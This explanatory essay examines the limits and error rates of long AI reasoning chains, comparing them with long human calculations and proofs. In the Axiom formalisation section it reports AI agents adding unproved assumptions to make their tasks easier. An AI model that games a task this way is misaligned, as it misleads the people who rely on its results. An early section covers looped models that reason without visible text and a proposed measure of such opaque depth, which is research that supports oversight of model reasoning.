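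These results show that AI can solve problems that would take people a very long time. As a rough minimum for a successful human solution, Binder uses 0.37 years of full-time research, or hundreds of hours, which is the estimated effort behind one mathematics paper. But the results can't be placed on METR's trend, because the time horizon requires success on half of all tasks of a given length, and famous solutions are chosen because they succeeded.

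### Reasoning that leaves no text

Token counts also exclude reasoning that a model does without writing it out. In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of its Astra model with "recurrent depth". Kahn (2026) explains the technique in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once. A transformer with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends the output of a block of layers back through the same block several times before it writes the next token. These repeated passes can do some of the reasoning without producing any text.

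A simple calculation shows how this affects comparisons of length:

sequential depth of a chain ≈ number of tokens × layers passed through per token

A chain of 20,000 tokens with 100 layers per token has a depth of 2 million layers. A looped model that passes each token through 200 layers reaches the same depth with 10,000 tokens, so its reasoning would seem half as long if measured only in tokens. The two chains aren't fully equivalent, because the looped model applies the same operations on each pass and has fewer written results to return to.

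The effect is probably modest for Astra. The LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By the formula above, the same number of tokens could represent at most about twice as much sequential computation as in GPT-4. That is small compared with the 20- to 60-fold increase in written tokens between two versions of Claude.

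The distortion could grow if later models loop more. The post's guess is that Astra uses three or four loops and that OpenAI might be able to raise the number later. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, can use 64 loops, but Loopie, a newer one with 20 billion, uses two. Researchers have also found that some looped models become unpredictable when they run more loops than in training, so hidden reasoning may have a similar training cap.

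Models of different sizes already have a similar problem. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, argues that more recurrent passes may let a model write fewer intermediate tokens, but that a larger ordinary model has the same advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol may need less written reasoning than the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna because it does more computation on each token.

Other techniques reduce how much of a long chain the model can read at once without changing how many tokens it writes. Kahn describes one called Prefix Sliding, which keeps the prompt and the last several thousand reasoning tokens and discards many of those in between. A model could write a million tokens this way but read only a small part of them at any moment, much as with the methods that clear the context during training.

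Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to quantify how much sequential computation a system can do without expressing it in readable language. Developers can determine this depth before training from the model's architecture, training recipe and intended settings. If laboratories published it with the length of the longest unbroken chain and the amount of text the model could still read, testers could compare reasoning lengths across models with and without recurrence.

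## How error-prone are very long human proofs and calculations?

David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that nobody can be certain of a long calculation, because people make mistakes in applying the rules of arithmetic even though the rules themselves are certain. His example is a long addition, which is a series of additions of two numbers. If each of these were certain, the total would be too. Since nobody is certain of a long total, he concluded that even a single addition must fall slightly short of certainty.

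Hume then argued that a person who estimates their own reliability may get the estimate wrong, may also misjudge how well they make such estimates, and so on without end. He thought each new doubt reduces the original confidence, so an endless series of doubts must reduce it to nothing. He didn't expect anyone to stop believing in arithmetic. Because people go on believing anyway, he concluded that belief depends more on feeling than on reasoning.

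*Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* reports that most commentators reject Hume's inference from endless doubts to no confidence, but it defends a version of that inference. Millican (2018) notes in *Hume's Pivotal Argument* that the argument does not appear in Hume's 1748 *Enquiry*.

The usual reply is that a quantity can shrink forever without reaching zero. A doubt about a judgment also leaves some chance that the result is right anyway:

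P(result right) = a × P(judgment right) + b × P(judgment wrong)

Suppose a is 99% and b is 50%, and the same figures apply to every judgment about a judgment. Confidence in the result starts at 99%. One further doubt lowers it to 98.5% and a second to 98.3%. Each doubt matters about half as much as the one before, so even an endless series lowers it only to 98.0%. Peijnenburg and Atkinson, two philosophers who repaired the argument to follow the rules of probability, found that a quantity does shrink to zero, but not the one many readers thought Hume meant.

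The reply does not refute the first part of Hume's argument, because a long sum is less certain than a short one. Hume also described ways to reduce this uncertainty. A mathematician grows more confident by rechecking a proof, and more still when friends approve it. Merchants rely on the structure of their accounts to catch mistakes that a skilled accountant would miss.

### Calculations by hand

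William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, calculated π by hand and published 607 decimal places in 1853 and 707 in 1873. Only the first 527 were right. Nobody noticed until the mid-1940s, when D. F. Ferguson calculated π with a different formula and got different digits from the 528th place on.

Shanks used the formula π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239), in which each arctangent is the sum of a long series of fractions. To reach 707 places, he needed about 650 fractions, some with more than 700 digits. William Rutherford had independently calculated 440 places in 1853, and they agreed with Shanks's, but the error was in the later places, which nobody had calculated twice.

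Shanks's calculation took roughly 450,000 digits of long division. If he left four or five mistakes uncorrected, his error rate was about one in 100,000 digits. GPT-5's error rate on running sums, one in 9,800 additions, is very roughly one in 25,000 digits. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, and Shanks had years to check his work, but neither rate is low enough to complete a calculation of millions of steps without a mistake.

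Errors were also common in the printed tables that navigators, astronomers and engineers used before computers. In 1834 the science writer Dionysius Lardner counted about 3,700 acknowledged errors in 40 volumes of tables. Some came from calculation and others from copying and typesetting.

Careful publishers had everything calculated twice, but duplicates are useful only if they fail independently, as in von Neumann's scheme for unreliable machines. For the British *Nautical Almanac*, two people worked out the same figures separately and a third compared them. Around 1770 the third person discovered that two of the people doing the calculations had been copying from each other, which made the comparison worthless. In 1827 Charles Babbage showed that many tables of logarithms contained the same errors because their compilers had copied from one another.

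### Fifty million squarings in a row

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) runs some of the longest strictly sequential calculations with a measured error rate. Its volunteers use their own computers to test whether numbers of the form 2ᵖ − 1 are prime. The traditional test starts with 4. Each step squares the current number, subtracts 2, divides by 2ᵖ − 1 and keeps the remainder. If the remainder is 0 after p − 2 steps, 2ᵖ − 1 is prime. For p = 7, the sequence is 4, 14, 67, 42, 111, 0, so 127 is prime.

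For p = 50 million, the test takes about 50 million squarings of numbers with up to 15 million digits. One error normally makes every later result wrong, so the test would miss a real prime. For many years GIMPS therefore ran each test again, usually on another volunteer's computer, and compared the final remainders. These comparisons showed that roughly 2% of tests were wrong, mainly because of faulty hardware.

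The horizon formula turns this into an error rate per squaring:

e = −ln(0.98) ÷ 50,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000004

That is about one error in 2.5 billion squarings. At that rate, the chance of a flawless run would fall to one half after 1.7 billion squarings. But the rate is an average across machines. Computers with faulty memory make many errors and sound ones make almost none, so most tests were less likely to contain an error than the average implies.

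Even at this rate, longer tests fail more often. The prime that GIMPS found in 2024 has p = 136,279,841, and a test of that length would go wrong about 5% of the time. Repeating the test doubles the amount of computation and reveals an error only after the whole calculation has ended.

In 2017 Robert Gerbicz found a check that takes much less computation. It works with a related test that starts with 3 and repeatedly squares, without subtracting 2. The program saves a number at regular intervals and keeps a running product of the saved numbers. Because the square of a product equals the product of the squares, squaring the running product as many times as there are steps in an interval turns every saved number in it into the next one.

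The repeated squaring shown earlier, with remainders after division by 3,233, can serve as an example. It went 5, 25, 625, 2,665, 2,557. Suppose the program saves every second number, which gives 5, 625 and 2,557. There are two ways to multiply all three:

- **Directly:** 5 × 625 is 3,125, and 3,125 × 2,557 leaves a remainder of 1,882.
- **By squaring:** squaring 3,125 twice gives 1,965 and then 1,023. This is the product of 625 and 2,557, and multiplying it by the missing 5 again leaves 1,882.

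If the third squaring had given 2,666 instead of 2,665, the last saved number would have been 1,422. The direct method would then leave 1,608 instead of 1,882, and the program would detect an error.

In a real test, the program might save every thousandth number and run the check every million squarings. The check then adds about 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 squarings per million steps, or about 0.2% more computation. If the two results differ, the program returns to the last point that passed and repeats at most a million squarings. An error is extremely unlikely to pass the check by coincidence.

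Such a check leaves almost no errors unnoticed, so by the earlier calculation it extends the horizon enormously. But it depends on a special property of squaring, and most steps in a proof or a chain of thought have no comparable check that covers a thousand of them at once.

### Errors in the longest proof

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry and proves that the list is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

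Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but the part about one family, called quasithin groups, was missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled this gap in 2004 with a 1,221-page proof. Mathematicians had relied on the classification for about two decades before anyone published a full proof. A further correction followed in 2008, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

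In October 2026 Axiom, an AI company, finished translating the proof into Lean, the program that checks formal proofs. The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Another 34 problems were serious enough for Axiom to call them noteworthy. An earlier project, *FormaTheoria* (2026), found errors in some of the same literature. These four examples range from trivial to serious:

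| Published work | Problem | Repair | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A textbook by Huppert | A factor in the wrong one of two divisibility conditions | Move the factor | *FormaTheoria* |
| A book by Peterfalvi | A lemma omits the condition that a certain number is odd | Add the condition | *FormaTheoria* |
| Aschbacher and Smith on quasithin groups | A lemma says that two quantities are always equal, but in one case they differ | Replace the equation with an inequality and extend an earlier part of the argument | Axiom |
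| A 1986 proof by John Walter | An operation that was supposed to stay within a family of groups can lead outside it | Prove the theorem by another route | Axiom |

Walter's error was the most substantial. It affected the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification needs. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true but its proof was flawed. Axiom consulted two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and its AI agents proved a new result that avoided the faulty step. 机器之心 reports that Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that used older methods and didn't need the new result.

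Thirty-four noteworthy problems in 15,000 pages is about one per 440 pages. If each page contains 30 steps of reasoning, which is a guess, that is roughly one per 13,000 steps. The figure counts only problems that remained after decades of reading.

It may also be too low. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument and still produce a valid formal proof. They found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. Such a translation proves the formal theorem but can hide an error in the original proof. 机器之心 describes a related problem early in Axiom's project, when agents added unproved assumptions to make their tasks easier. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines of code that depended on them.

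### The Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem

In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, completed with Samuel Ferguson's help. The proof shows that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual way of stacking oranges. It combined about 300 pages of text with long computer calculations. After several years, the 12 referees reported that they were "99% certain" the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations.

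Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales began a project to produce one for the Kepler conjecture, and the team finished it in 2014. During the project, they reorganized the argument and published a list of errors in the original proof. The theorem and the referees' overall judgment were right, even though the text the referees had read contained mistakes.

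Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a more serious flaw. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993, after about seven years of work. Nick Katz, a referee, asked about a step he could not follow, which led to the discovery that Wiles had not established an essential bound. The proof was incomplete for about a year. In September 1994 Wiles, working with Richard Taylor, repaired it by returning to an approach he had set aside years earlier.

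Not every flawed proof survives in this way. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a fatal error. The theorem is true, but the first correct proof, which used some of Kempe's ideas, came only in 1976.

### How often published proofs are wrong

Few people have tried to measure the share of published mathematics papers that contain errors. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen papers in areas of personal interest. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. If "a few dozen" means between 30 and 60, at least 8% to 17% of the papers contained an error.

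This sample is small, informal and not random, and it misses any errors that the AI overlooked. It also doesn't measure how many theorems are false, because a real mistake in a paper can be as small as a missing condition.

Corrections are a poor measure of the true error rate because mathematicians rarely publish them. Castillo-Ramirez says that specialists often know about mistakes in papers that remain uncorrected. When a correction is published, the main result may still hold. For example, *Corrigendum to "Transitive permutation groups with trivial four point stabilizers"* (2026) replaces a lemma in an earlier paper and confirms that the paper's main result for simple groups is correct.

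Counting only retractions gives much lower error rates. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, reports on the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Within about a month, OpenAI had retracted three of the papers without Lean code, or about 0.8% of them, because of a sign error. This figure is weak evidence about human mathematics, because AI wrote the papers and a month is a short time to find errors. But it does show how much an error rate depends on whether one counts all mistakes or only those that force a retraction.

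### Why most errors in proofs are not fatal

A calculation needs every intermediate value to be exactly right, but a proof can often tolerate some error in its intermediate results. For example, an author may prove that a quantity is at most 5 when the argument only needs it to be at most 10. If the correct bound turns out to be 7, the lemma is false as stated but the theorem still follows. The false equation in the work on quasithin groups was harder to fix because later steps used it, but a weaker statement and some extra work were enough to repair the proof.

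None of Axiom's 34 noteworthy problems overturned the classification. If each had an independent 10% chance of being impossible to repair, the chance that all 34 could be repaired would be about 3%, so probably fewer than 10% of errors of this kind are fatal. But mathematicians had already spent decades finding the worst problems. The classification is also famous partly because it survived, and a sample that included failed proofs such as Kempe's would have a higher share of fatal errors.

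Long proofs are also less deep than their page counts suggest. *FormaTheoria* mapped the statements needed for the Bender–Suzuki theorem, an important part of the classification. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the map has 30,298 statements, but the longest chain in which each depends on the one before has only 458. A false statement casts doubt only on the results that depend on it, and it can be repaired without redoing the rest. In a GIMPS test, by contrast, each squaring uses the result of the one before, so an error at the tenth spoils the following 50 million.

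Mathematicians can also recover from a failed step because several routes may lead to the same result, as Axiom discovered with the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, describes a group of mathematicians who are rewriting the whole proof of the classification. A second proof helps mathematicians find mistakes in the first, and the theorem would still be proved if the first failed.

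Known results and examples also expose errors. A lemma about all groups has to hold for the groups that mathematicians already understand, so one exception among them refutes it. Specific counterexamples exposed both of the serious errors in the table. An error that leads to a false conclusion about a familiar object will probably not last long, but an error can survive for decades if the conclusion is true, as Walter's did.

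Finally, an important proof has many readers, who bring different knowledge and use its results in their own work, but not all of them check it. *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker's history of the classification, discusses the roles of trust and consensus. Hardly anyone could have checked all 15,000 pages alone. Walter's error lasted 40 years in a theorem that many others relied on.

### Comparison with a chain of thought

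A model working alone in one chain of thought can use some of these protections. It can test a claim against examples and compare it with the many known results from its training. Claude did both during Anthropic's 2026 project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, according to the project's log. While working on the equation y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15, it substituted x = 5 and y = 9, found that both sides equal 90, and compared its conclusion with a published classification.

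A model can only partly check its work by repeating it. It can solve a problem again by another method, but its second attempt is no more independent of the first than the work of the two *Nautical Almanac* calculators who copied from each other. A single unaided chain of reasoning also has no outside reader like Katz, whose question exposed a flaw that Wiles had not noticed in seven years of work on his proof.

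A chain of thought also differs from a published proof in its purpose. It is a search for a solution, whereas a proof presents the result of a search after the author has removed the dead ends and checked what is left. A mathematician's notebooks would be a fairer comparison for a chain of thought. They may well contain as many errors and abandoned ideas as a model's reasoning, but nobody seems to have measured this. The fair comparison for a published proof is the solution a model presents after its reasoning, preferably once other people or programs have checked it.

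Long calculations more closely resemble an unbroken chain, because the work itself is the sequence of steps. They also leave less room for error than most reasoning. The error in Shanks's value of π went uncorrected for more than 70 years because nobody had repeated the last part of the calculation, and GIMPS needed outside checks even though its error rate was hundreds of thousands of times lower than GPT-5's on running sums.

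## Is there a limit that training cannot remove?

If long reasoning has a built-in limit, the most likely cause is attention, the operation a transformer uses to retrieve information from earlier text. Attention has to pick out the few tokens that matter for the next step, and every token the model writes adds another candidate.

### How attention spreads

For each new token, the model computes a query, a list of numbers that represents what it is looking for. It compares the query with a key for every token so far, and each comparison gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

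weight of a token = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The model then combines information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so every irrelevant token takes a little weight from the relevant one. If the relevant token's score is higher than all the others by s, and the others are equal, its weight among n tokens is

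exp(s) ÷ (exp(s) + n − 1)

With a lead of 6, the relevant token gets 80% of the weight among 100 tokens, 29% among 1,000 and 4% among 10,000.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that this dilution must eventually happen in any transformer that has a finite vocabulary and uses softmax over all its text. Once training has fixed the model's parameters, the scores can differ by only a limited amount, so every attention weight approaches zero as the text grows. They also trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as the sets grew.

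The proof doesn't place the limit near current lengths. When the researchers gave two of Google's Gemma models about 4,000 tokens of code, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged just under 6 across heads, but it reached 14.8 in one model and 32.7 in the other. With a lead of 14.8, a token could keep 96% of the weight among 100,000 tokens. The lead needed to keep 99% of the weight also grows slowly, from about 11.5 among 1,000 tokens to 18.4 among a million.

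Training could in principle produce such leads, but Veličković and colleagues point out that they require large parameters, which encourage overfitting. Their partial remedy, adaptive temperature, sharpens the attention weights when the model runs. Putting all the weight on the highest-scoring token would remove dilution completely, but in a long text that token is sometimes the wrong one.

Some researchers think dilution already harms reasoning. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) found that open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters did worse when their earlier reasoning stayed in their context. It calls this a structural limitation of standard attention and suggests that models should summarize their progress and delete the rest. Similarly, Cao and Xie found that deleting old text restored most of a small model's lost accuracy. But old text can also mislead a model, and neither result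 shows whether the same models could learn to ignore it.

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) argues for a more general limit. In its mathematical model, noise builds up along a single chain, and the language model's ability to tell the right direction from the wrong one decays exponentially. Past a critical length, the chain becomes unreliable, although using short segments with resets between them can avoid the decay. The theorem assumes that disturbances persist, so, like LeCun's formula, it describes a chain that doesn't repair its errors.

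### The permutation puzzles

*The Deterministic Horizon*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, offers the most specific evidence for a limit that training can't remove. Its main task is to rearrange a list by swapping neighbors. For example, three swaps turn 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5:

- 1, 3, 4, 2, 5
- 1, 3, 2, 4, 5
- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

A puzzle's depth is the fewest swaps needed to solve it. A simple search program solves each puzzle in under a tenth of a second. The researchers gave the puzzles to 12 models and accepted any sequence of swaps that produced the target, even if it was longer than necessary.

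GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. Across the 12 models, accuracy fell to 50% at depths between 19 and 31. The paper calls this point the deterministic horizon. The researchers then tried several ways to improve accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps:

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encouraging the model to reason longer | +0.6 to +1.2 points |
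| Stating the smallest number of swaps needed | +3.6 to +6.9 points |
| Fine-tuning one model on 5,000 shortest solutions | +0.9 points |
| Access to a program that solves the puzzle | From 17–42% to 76–94% |

Fine-tuning improved Llama-3.1-8B by 6.2 points on puzzles of depth 10 or less but by only 0.2 points beyond depth 40. The researchers interpret this as a limit imposed by the architecture. The horizon was somewhat longer for larger models, at 28 swaps for those with 70 or 72 billion parameters compared with 19 or 20 for those with 7 or 8 billion. Reducing one model's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 shortened its horizon only from 28 swaps to 27.

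The explanation they propose is that a model's error rate rises as it goes along. For GPT-4o, they estimate

error rate at step d = 0.02 + 0.001 × d

which is about 2% at the start and 5% at step 30. Adding up the error rates gives an approximate limit on the chance of m correct steps in a row:

P(no errors) ≤ exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m²)

With the rising error rate, the chance of a flawless run falls to 50% after 22 steps, compared with about 34 steps at a constant 2%. After 100 steps, the chance is less than 0.1% with the rising rate and about 13% with the constant one. If attention really does make error rates rise this way, models are much less likely to complete long unaided calculations correctly than the ordinary horizon formula suggests.

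### Does attention explain the horizon?

The paper's measurements give only weak support for this explanation. Its theoretical limit on how much information attention can carry is far too high to matter here. The researchers estimate the capacity of one layer at about 18,000 bits, while the order of a 16-item list takes only 44 bits. They acknowledge this and argue that the problem must instead be a gradual loss of usable capacity at each step.

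The formula for the rising error rate contains a decay rate, set at 0.15, and a length over which attention remains usable, set at 150 steps. The data determine only their ratio, 0.001. Values of 1.5 and 1,500 would give the same curve, so the experiment doesn't show that attention remains usable for about 150 steps.

The researchers also measured how widely attention spread in five open models, using entropy, which rises as the weights become more even. Entropy rose by at least 0.023 bits per step from a typical level of about 4.2 bits, an increase of 0.55% per step. Attention would have to worsen by about 5% per step to explain the rise in errors, so the measured spread accounts for about 11% of the required change. The researchers attribute the rest to a loss of attention on the most important tokens, which they didn't measure separately.

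Entropy and errors were correlated, but both increase as a chain gets longer, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Some rise in entropy is also inevitable because a longer text has more tokens for attention to spread over.

Deeper puzzles also have longer lists, because a list of eight items never needs more than 28 swaps. The deepest puzzles use 12 or 16 items. A model might make more mistakes per swap on these puzzles because it must copy a longer list, even if its error rate stays constant within each puzzle. In two other tasks, following a simple machine through its states and tracing a logic circuit, the researchers varied length and size separately and found similar horizons. But a constant error rate of 3% per step would also give a horizon of 23 steps, so these horizons don't show that errors become more frequent.

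Many of the failures have possible causes other than a limit that training cannot remove. In a sample of 2,847 failed chains, 35% put an item in the wrong place and 27% carried out a swap incorrectly. Another 21% declared success too early and 11% went in circles, habits that training might change. Errors were 2.9 times as likely after a wrong step (8.9%) as after a correct one (3.1%), which resembles self-conditioning.

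The fine-tuning experiment is too narrow to establish a ceiling. It used one 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 5,000 examples with three passes through the data. The researchers varied the mix of easy and hard puzzles in training, and the gain stayed below 2 points each time. But the model learned only to imitate flawless, direct solutions, so it never practiced noticing or repairing its own mistakes. The researchers didn't try reinforcement learning or training on gradually longer puzzles. They also decided that a gain of 5 points would count against a ceiling, and simply stating the number of swaps met that threshold on average.

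Models can complete far longer runs without an error on other tasks. By the paper's formula, GPT-4o has an 80% chance of a flawless run only up to about 9 steps. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with the same reliability. Those steps were easier and the model was newer, but both tasks require exact intermediate results, so attention can't impose a general limit near 30 steps. The largest models in that study were still almost perfect after 100 turns when all their earlier answers were correct, which is evidence against the idea that errors rise steadily from length alone.

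The permutation chains were not especially long, either. GPT-4o wrote about 1,850 tokens per puzzle on average. The results show that models can be very unreliable at tracking a list, but they provide little evidence about whether attention fails after 100,000 tokens.

The accuracy of 76% to 94% with a solver shows how much a tool can help when someone can write a program for the task. It doesn't show how well a model would reason with better attention, because the program finds the whole solution. Most of the remaining failures came from errors in formatting the request or copying the result. Even with the tool, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% on the shallowest puzzles to 82% on the deepest.

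### Hard problems and almost-correct answers

Another argument for a limit depends on the difficulty of problems rather than the capacity of attention. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies small looped models that solve Sudoku puzzles, mazes and other tasks without writing out their reasoning. Each pass through the loop updates the model's internal state, which the researchers can decode into a candidate solution. They started the model from tens of thousands of slightly different states and counted how many passes it took to settle on an answer each time.

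Neighboring starting states took similar numbers of passes on easy problems, but on hard ones an extremely small change in the starting state could greatly increase the number. A map of the pass counts looked like a fractal, with fine detail that continued under magnification.

The delays occurred near saddle points. A saddle point is a state that draws the model in from most directions but lets it escape in a few others, much as a ball can slow down on a pass between hills before rolling down the far side. The researchers decoded these states and found almost correct solutions, which were dead ends in mazes and grids with a repeated digit in Sudoku.

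A training experiment shows where the saddle points come from. The researchers trained a small transformer to solve eight equations with eight unknowns. Each unknown could be 0, 1 or 2, so there were 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, the model settled smoothly on whichever answer was nearest, usually a wrong one. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers stopped being stable and became saddle points. The model could now move away from them and reach the right answer, but it often lingered near them first. Accuracy rose abruptly, and solution times became irregular.

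In this experiment, training replaced wrong answers with slower reasoning. Lai and colleagues conclude that hard problems inevitably slow reasoning down. Their evidence is a strong correlation across several models and tasks, which does not prove the claim. But the idea is plausible, because any solver, including a person, may have to examine some of the near-solutions when a problem has many.

The study doesn't show that accuracy must fall. Its main measurements exclude cases where fewer than 90% of the starting states led to the model's final solution, or where more than 1% ran out of passes. They therefore describe how long the model takes to succeed, not how often it fails.

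Delays can still reduce accuracy when computation is limited. Suppose 90% of attempts at a problem finish correctly within 50,000 tokens, and the rest need up to a million. With a budget of 50,000 tokens, the model fails 10% of the time, even though it never settles on a wrong answer. If the delays depend on chance early in the attempt, a second independent attempt with the same budget would reduce the failure rate to 1%.

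It is also unclear how well these results apply to written reasoning. A looped model replaces its internal state at each pass, while a chain of thought keeps failed attempts in the context, which could make it harder for the model to abandon a near-solution. But written reasoning usually involves some randomness in the choice of each token, which could help the model move on.

### What written steps make possible

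The case against a built-in limit begins with proofs about what transformers can compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* shows how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any algorithm. The machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, following a fixed table of rules.

The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. To produce the next token, the transformer does three things:

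1. **It finds the machine's position.** One attention head averages all the moves so far, counting a move to the right as +1 and a move to the left as −1. After right, right, left, right, the average is 0.5 over four moves, which means the machine is two cells to the right of its start.
2. **It finds the symbol in that cell.** Another head looks for the most recent token that records a change there. If there isn't one, the cell still has its original contents.
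3. **It applies the rule.** The part of the network that follows attention looks up what the machine does with this state and symbol.

The chain of thought serves as the machine's memory, so the transformer never needs to hold the whole tape in its internal state. It can reconstruct any cell from the record of changes. A machine that takes t steps needs a chain of t tokens, plus the tokens of the answer. If the chain can grow as any power of the input length, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time. The paper also cites a 2023 result by Guhao Feng and colleagues that a chain of thought lets transformers solve an arithmetic problem they probably can't solve without one.

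However, the construction avoids dilution by assuming that attention gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and exactly zero to all others, which softmax can't do. The numbers inside the network also need more digits as the chain gets longer, although this increase is only logarithmic in the chain's length.

Later work removes some of these idealizations. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, includes a result for ordinary softmax attention in which precision grows just as slowly. This is consistent with the proof that attention must spread, because more precise numbers allow larger differences between scores. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) instead keeps precision low and adds layers. The number of layers required grows with the logarithm of the maximum number of steps, so going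 from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the number of layers.

These results show that the resources needed for longer chains can grow very slowly, so any limit for a network as large as today's models could be far beyond current lengths. They don't show that one fixed network can reason indefinitely.

The proofs also use parameters chosen by hand, so they don't show that training would find them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* notes that its result doesn't directly imply that transformers can learn to use the steps effectively. Training may instead find a shortcut that works only on the training examples, or an approximate procedure that fails in longer chains.

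### What training can find

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) close part of this gap in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. They prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a very small transformer to follow a series of moves in writing. They also show that the kind of move determines how far this skill extends beyond the training length.

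One task resembles turning a dial, where exactly one rotation takes the pointer from any position to any other. After training on problems with only one or two moves, the model can solve much longer ones.

The other resembles following a ball under one of several cups as someone rearranges them. The model does much worse here, and the proof guarantees only that it can handle problems a fixed number of times longer than those in training. With five cups, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move the ball from the second place to the fourth, so a model that attends to the wrong rearrangement still has a one-in-five chance of getting the right answer. Training does little to focus its attention sharply on the right one, and that attention becomes too diluted in longer problems.

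In this case, dilution comes from a weakness in the training examples, and more training can fix it. In each round, the model solves problems twice as long as before and trains on its own solutions, so ten rounds multiply the length it can handle by about a thousand. The proof covers lengths up to the maximum that the task allows. In experiments with five items, several rounds made the model about as good at rearrangements as at rotations.

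The result is relevant to the permutation puzzles because theorists believe that tracking rearrangements of five or more items is impossible in general without written steps. But the model had only one layer and a simplified form of attention. It was given the moves instead of finding them, and it followed one item rather than a whole list. The researchers also measured accuracy with the correct earlier steps in view, so the proof doesn't show that a model can recover from its mistakes.

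### The evidence for each failure

Long reasoning fails for several reasons, so training may be able to fix some of these failures but not others. Researchers could test each cause separately.

| Failure | Best evidence that it is built in | Best evidence that training reduces it | Experiment that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | A few problems cause the same loss repeatedly (Zhou, Rong and Lin) | Newer models mostly do best on mathematics and science at their highest effort setting (Sun and colleagues) | Continue many chains from the same correct points before and after training that rewards keeping a correct answer |
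| Distraction by irrelevant details | Claude Opus 4 got worse under all three sets of instructions (Gema and colleagues) | o3 stayed nearly perfect on the mathematical distractors (Gema and colleagues) | Train on some kinds of distractor and test on new kinds at several budgets |
| Unnoticed errors | Small models rarely corrected their own wrong conclusions (Phan and colleagues) | A model trained on R1's reasoning let fewer planted errors through (Jia and Mu) | Measure unnoticed errors per step in long chains at several stages of training |
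| Mistakes that lead to more mistakes | Even GPT-5 did worse after seeing a wrong draft (Cheng and colleagues) | The effect disappeared on running sums when Qwen3 models used thinking (Sinha and colleagues) | Plant errors inside one long chain before and after reinforcement learning |
| Diluted attention | With fixed parameters, attention must eventually spread (Veličković and colleagues) | Self-training doubled the solvable length each round in a small model (Huang and colleagues) | Add irrelevant text to a fixed problem and train a large model at increasing lengths |
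| Wandering and delay | Looped models linger near almost-correct solutions on hard problems (Lai and colleagues) | DASH reduced abandoned approaches by 41%, though accuracy rose only 1.3 points (Lee, Dai and colleagues) | Give trained and untrained models unlimited budgets and compare both solution times and final accuracy |
| Loops | Any model may loop on a hard enough problem, according to a conjecture by Pipis and colleagues | Retraining on R1's reasoning roughly halved loops in Qwen3-8B (Duan and colleagues) | Raise problem difficulty for successive models and see whether looping always returns |
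| No gain beyond the training cap | Ten open models gained little beyond about 16,000 tokens (Setlur and colleagues) | e3 kept improving at twice its training cap (Setlur and colleagues) | Train a leading model with a known cap and test single chains at 2, 4, 8 and 16 times that length |
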